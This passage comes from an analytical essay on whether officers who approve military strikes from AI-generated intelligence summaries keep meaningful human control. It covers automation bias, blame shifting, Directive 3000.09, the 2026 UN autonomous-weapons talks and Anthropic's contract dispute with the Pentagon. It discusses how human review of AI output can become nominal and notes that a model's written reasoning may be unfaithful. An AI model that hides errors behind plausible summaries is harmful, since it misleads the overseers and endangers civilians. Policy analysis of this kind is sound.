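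- **Tracking:** The system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would not bomb a clinic, then the arrival of a clinic in a warehouse should change what the targeting cell does.
- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognizes that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

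Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so an automatic system could meet both. A targeting cell could fail both even if an officer signs every strike. Tracking failed at Minab because the target database stayed the same after an analyst recorded the changes at the school in 2019. Tracing is harder to judge while the inquiry is unpublished. It would require someone who understood, among other things, that the Maven Smart System did not search for outdated intelligence, but some of the staff reportedly believed it did.

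A cell that noticed nine clinics out of ten would respond to the commander's reasons most of the time, but the theory's two conditions don't set a threshold for how often it must do so.

### Judgment, control and the Red Cross

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Since 2012, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 has required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation. Commanders can also exercise judgment when they decide to deploy a weapon, without supervising each shot.

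American diplomats defended this wording in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. They argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if the operator reflexively approved the strikes it recommended. This is very close to Article 36's complaint about the fire button. The American standard would be demanding if it applied to summaries, because an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds has almost no time for judgment.

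The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, focuses on limiting the weapons. According to Amoroso and colleagues, its 2021 position is that people must be able to assess whether a weapon is confined to lawful targets and to intervene if it is not. This requires limits on how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates. In August 2026, the ICRC also called for banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to military objectives "by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a warehouse becomes one only through its use. Staff learn about such use from intelligence reports and summaries of them.

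Amoroso and colleagues adapt the 2021 requirement to decision support. In their version, people must be able to assess whether the software's inferences are true, form well-informed judgments about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. A commander who receives only a summary, with no access to its sources, cannot meet the first of these conditions.

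### Is approving a strike from a summary meaningful control?

The case against approving strikes on the strength of a model's summary has four premises:

1. A person has meaningful control over a strike only if they could discover that the target was wrong and could then stop the strike.
2. To discover this, they would have to compare the summary with other evidence.
3. An officer who approves a strike on the strength of a model's summary makes no such comparison.
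4. Nobody else in the process makes it for them.

If all four are true, the officer's approval is not meaningful control. Critics often leave out the fourth premise, but the argument needs it.

In a hypothetical case, three officers must each approve a strike on a warehouse. The reports mention a clinic on the ground floor, but the summary leaves it out.

| Premise | Officer who reads only the summary | Officer who can open the sources but has one minute | Officer who checks a sample of files |
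|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control requires being able to discover a mistake | This officer can refuse the strike but can't learn of the clinic | This officer could find the clinic in a short report but probably not in a long file | This officer could find the clinic if the warehouse is in the sample |
| 2. Discovery requires other evidence | True, unless the summary contradicts itself | True, though one recent image might be enough | True |
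| 3. The officer makes no comparison | True | Partly true | False for sampled files, true for the rest |
| 4. Nobody else makes it | Depends on the staff | Depends on the staff | Depends on the staff |

When an officer reads only the summary, human control of the strike depends on whether someone else checked the summary against the reports. If an analyst read all the reports, compared them with the summary and signed it, the staff as a whole may have had control, even if the officer added nothing. If the analyst read only the model's text, nobody had control. The officer can't tell which happened unless the file records who checked the summary and against what.

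An officer with one minute can read about 250 words, which is at most a page. That is enough to answer a narrow question, such as the date of the newest image, but not to read a 40-page file. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between an inherent shortage of time and one that superiors create. In nuclear early warning, a missile may arrive less than 30 minutes after launch, and nobody can extend that time. They add that faster software may not give leaders more time to think, because checking its warnings takes up the time it saves. In Gaza, by contrast, an Israeli source told +972 Magazine that officers felt they were judged by how many targets they produced. A commander who allows one minute for a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow causes the officer's lack of control.

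Thoroughly checking a random sample of files gives an officer some idea of how often the summaries are wrong, and so some control over whether to keep using them. For the unchecked files, though, the officer is no better able to stop a wrong strike than someone who read only the summaries. Suppose 10 of 200 files wrongly describe a civilian building as military, and the officer checks 20. On average, the officer will find one mistake. If the officer then approves the other 180 files, an average of nine wrong strikes will go ahead.

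This second kind of control matters on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account because their tracing condition requires someone who understands how the system performs. But the law of war requires feasible checks on each target, and knowing the error rate doesn't guarantee restraint. If +972's sources are right, Israeli commanders used Lavender's names even though they knew that about one in ten was wrong, so that choice was their own.

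The four-premise argument is therefore sound when nobody on the staff has compared the summary with anything else. Critics apply it too broadly if they use it against every commander who approves a strike after reading a summary.

### Four objections

Commanders have always relied on summaries from their staff, and few people would say they lost control of their wars by doing so. A staff officer who writes a summary has usually read the reports, can answer questions about them, and can be punished for inventing things. The same is true of an analyst who reads the reports and then signs a model's draft, so it matters little who wrote the sentences. If the analyst skips the reports, nobody in the chain knows the evidence. The precedent of staff summaries therefore supports using a model as a drafting tool, but not the uses that save the most time, where the analyst doesn't read the reports.

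Critics also object that "meaningful" is vague. So are "feasible" and "excessive" in existing law, but armies have given those words some content through manuals, training and investigations. Meaningful human control has less of this practice to define it, and some governments deny that such language adds anything to the law. After UN experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey stated that the report's references to human judgment and control set no new legal standards, according to a United Nations transcript. The vagueness is a bigger problem for a duty officer than for a diplomat, because an army can't easily test whether the officer's control was meaningful. It can, however, require the officer to open the newest image of a building and write down the date of the image.

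A third objection is that people make more mistakes than machines. If the software is more accurate than an officer who has no extra information and can't tell which of its answers are wrong, each veto is more likely to do harm than good. This is a strong argument against asking people to second-guess software when they have nothing to check it against, but it gives little reason not to show them evidence such as a recent photograph.

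People contribute more than accuracy. Amoroso and colleagues give them three roles: catching failures, bearing responsibility and acting as moral agents. Better software reduces the need for people to catch failures, but it doesn't settle whether the likely deaths of six patients would be excessive.

Shereshevsky objects that scholars predict without evidence that officers will approve whatever software recommends, and experiments with Israeli personnel and West Point cadets found considerable resistance to software's advice. These findings are a good reason not to assume that officers will approve everything. But distrusting the software doesn't amount to meaningful control, because an officer who rejects every third target on a hunch responds to the facts about those targets no better than one who approves them all.

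### Who takes the blame

Requiring a human signature can also harm the person who signs. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure can fall on someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a nominal human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the organizations behind it.

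The aftermath of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown partly fits this description. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, although the Army had chosen the automatic mode and known about the weaknesses in Patriot's classifications. Central Command disciplined nobody.

Amoroso and colleagues cite an argument by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that officials expect personal blame if they override an algorithm and turn out to be wrong, but can blame the algorithm if they follow it. This gives them a reason to comply whether or not they trust it.

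An officer may approve a target because following the software feels safe, and an inquiry may then hold them responsible because they signed the approval. To assign blame fairly, investigators would need to know what the officer could see, how much time they had and who set that limit, none of which the signature records.

### American rules leave out decision support

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyzes intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. The directive therefore applies to a missile that homes in on a building an officer has selected, but not to the program that identified the building for the officer.

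Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. Under their proposal:

- The military would name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.
- Operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle.
- Systems would keep logs and readable records of their reasoning.
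- Lawyers would have to review decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare".

Logs would help an inquiry like the one into Minab. The reasoning records are less certain to help, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognize this and want the Pentagon to consider requiring faithful records when it buys a system. Naming an accountable person is useful only if that person has the evidence and the time to refuse. Otherwise, the Pentagon would be appointing someone to take the blame, much as Elish describes. The second item would also need many more staff than the Pentagon seems to want, because doing it "carefully" would take more than a few seconds, and there were 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day.

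In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua citing The Washington Post, that the government had not published a new version by late September. The deadline alone does not show whether an update would extend the directive to decision support or loosen its existing rules on weapons.

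At a congressional hearing on September 16, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is the same as the fire-button argument from 13 years earlier. Officers who approve AI-supported targets still have no directive written for that purpose.

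### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of governmental experts does most of the detailed work.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* called on states to take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". It also said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep autonomous weapons within the law. States were to provide understandable interfaces and train staff in what the weapons could and could not do.

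Even as written, the clause on automation bias offered weak protection, because it used "should", not "must", and did not name any measures. States would find training the easiest measure to adopt, but it has had disappointing results in experiments. The clause also applied only to autonomous weapons, so it would have covered an operator supervising a drone that picks its own targets, but not an analyst reading a summary.

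Before the experts' final session, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the draft's requirements that humans exercise judgment and control and that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch (2026) made a similar request and wanted the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control", so that nobody could read "control" as control by a machine.

On September 4, the group adopted its report by consensus after American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that the two delegations removed the requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The Post relied on documents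 and on three people familiar with the closed meeting. IANS does not list the automation bias clause among the deletions, though its list may be incomplete.

The deleted rule on reviewing targets was the most relevant of the three for staff who work with summaries. It would have bound only users of autonomous weapons, but campaigners could have cited it as a precedent when asking for the same rule for decision support.

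The convention's members then held a review conference in Geneva that ended on November 21. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations.

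*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the text shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is partisan, but its description of the result matches the news report. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol. By Friday night, the proposal had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it was to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 both had been removed.

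Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. States have at least agreed to produce a text and set a deadline. But that text will also need consensus, so Russia or the United States can remove a clause on automation bias or human review as easily as in September.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would pursue a separate agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, which is a different problem from an officer who signs too quickly. Rules on oversight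 and incident disclosure could help with both if governments applied them to their armed forces.

### Would a treaty on autonomous weapons cover summaries?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover an ordinary summary, because a person decides whether to strike. The experts' September 2026 definition covers weapons and other components that together can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in.

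But the boundary is less clear than it looks. The legal scholar Aurel Sari compares the definition with earlier drafts in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Those drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The final text only requires the components to be "operating together". The chair of the talks said the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, an analysis program may process the data, and any of several weapons may fire, and the combination can be different each time.

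The definition also depends on what a system can do. Suppose an army's network could send a target from a language model's report to a drone without anyone's approval, but the army's rules require an officer to approve it. On a literal reading, the network might still count as an autonomous weapon, and the language model might count as part of it. Sari notes that states might then have to review such components for legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

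If the system cannot attack without an officer's approval, the language model falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the officer approves every target within seconds. An army could therefore avoid rules on autonomous weapons by adding a required approval step. For most summaries, the relevant rule is still the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, which applies whatever software the staff use.

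### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company's contract terms can also restrict military AI. In the best-known dispute over such terms, Anthropic wanted to keep two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was not about intelligence summaries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. He also argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

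The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Officials said they had no interest in the two uses Anthropic feared. They argued that the law and the military's own policies should set the limits, and that a supplier should not have a say in operations. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. The government replied that it could not depend in wartime on a company that might restrict its product.

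In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that Anthropic was likely to show that they were illegal retaliation. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled the dispute, which was still in court in November.

Anthropic and the Pentagon both accepted that Claude could analyze foreign intelligence, but Amodei's argument about reliability also applies to this use. If a model is not reliable enough to choose a target alone, an officer who sees only its summary does little to make up for that. The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments should write the rules of war. Its reliance on existing policy is less convincing for decision support, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

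Contract terms would also be hard to enforce here. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have known whether an officer had opened the source reports. An army can switch suppliers too, as the Pentagon did.

### When every strike is lawful

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that even if well-informed officers checked every target and every strike was lawful, decision-support systems could still make war far more destructive, because they produce lawful targets so quickly.

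The law of war does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and process more targets. As Shereshevsky explains, software removes that last limit and pushes armies closer to doing all that the law allows.

The proportionality rule doesn't prevent this, because it compares civilian harm with military advantage one attack at a time. Suppose each strike is lawful and kills one civilian on average. A staff that finds and strikes 100 targets a year would cause 100 civilian deaths. At 50 targets a day, the rate Shereshevsky uses as an illustration, it would cause 18,250 a year.

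Shany and Shereshevsky consider stricter rules for strikes that rely on decision support. One rule would presume that a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another would allow civilian harm only when the target is especially valuable. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would have to agree on what counts as a high-value target, and that a defender could exploit the rule by placing more of its forces among civilians. A fixed number can also become a quota in practice, because staff may treat any harm below it as acceptable. Israeli officers reportedly had permission to risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike.

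The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, and it depends on what armies would do without the software. An army determined to cause widespread destruction might use human analysts instead, or bomb with less information. Having more targets to choose from could also let a restrained commander pick those with the fewest civilians nearby. The danger is greatest where hostility is deep and commanders want to strike every target they are allowed to.

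Supporters of human review rarely mention that it also limits the number of strikes. If someone has to spend half an hour with the sources before each strike, ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts can clear at most 160 targets a day. This restores some of the old practical restraint, but it also gives a commander who wants 1,000 strikes a reason to resist the rule.
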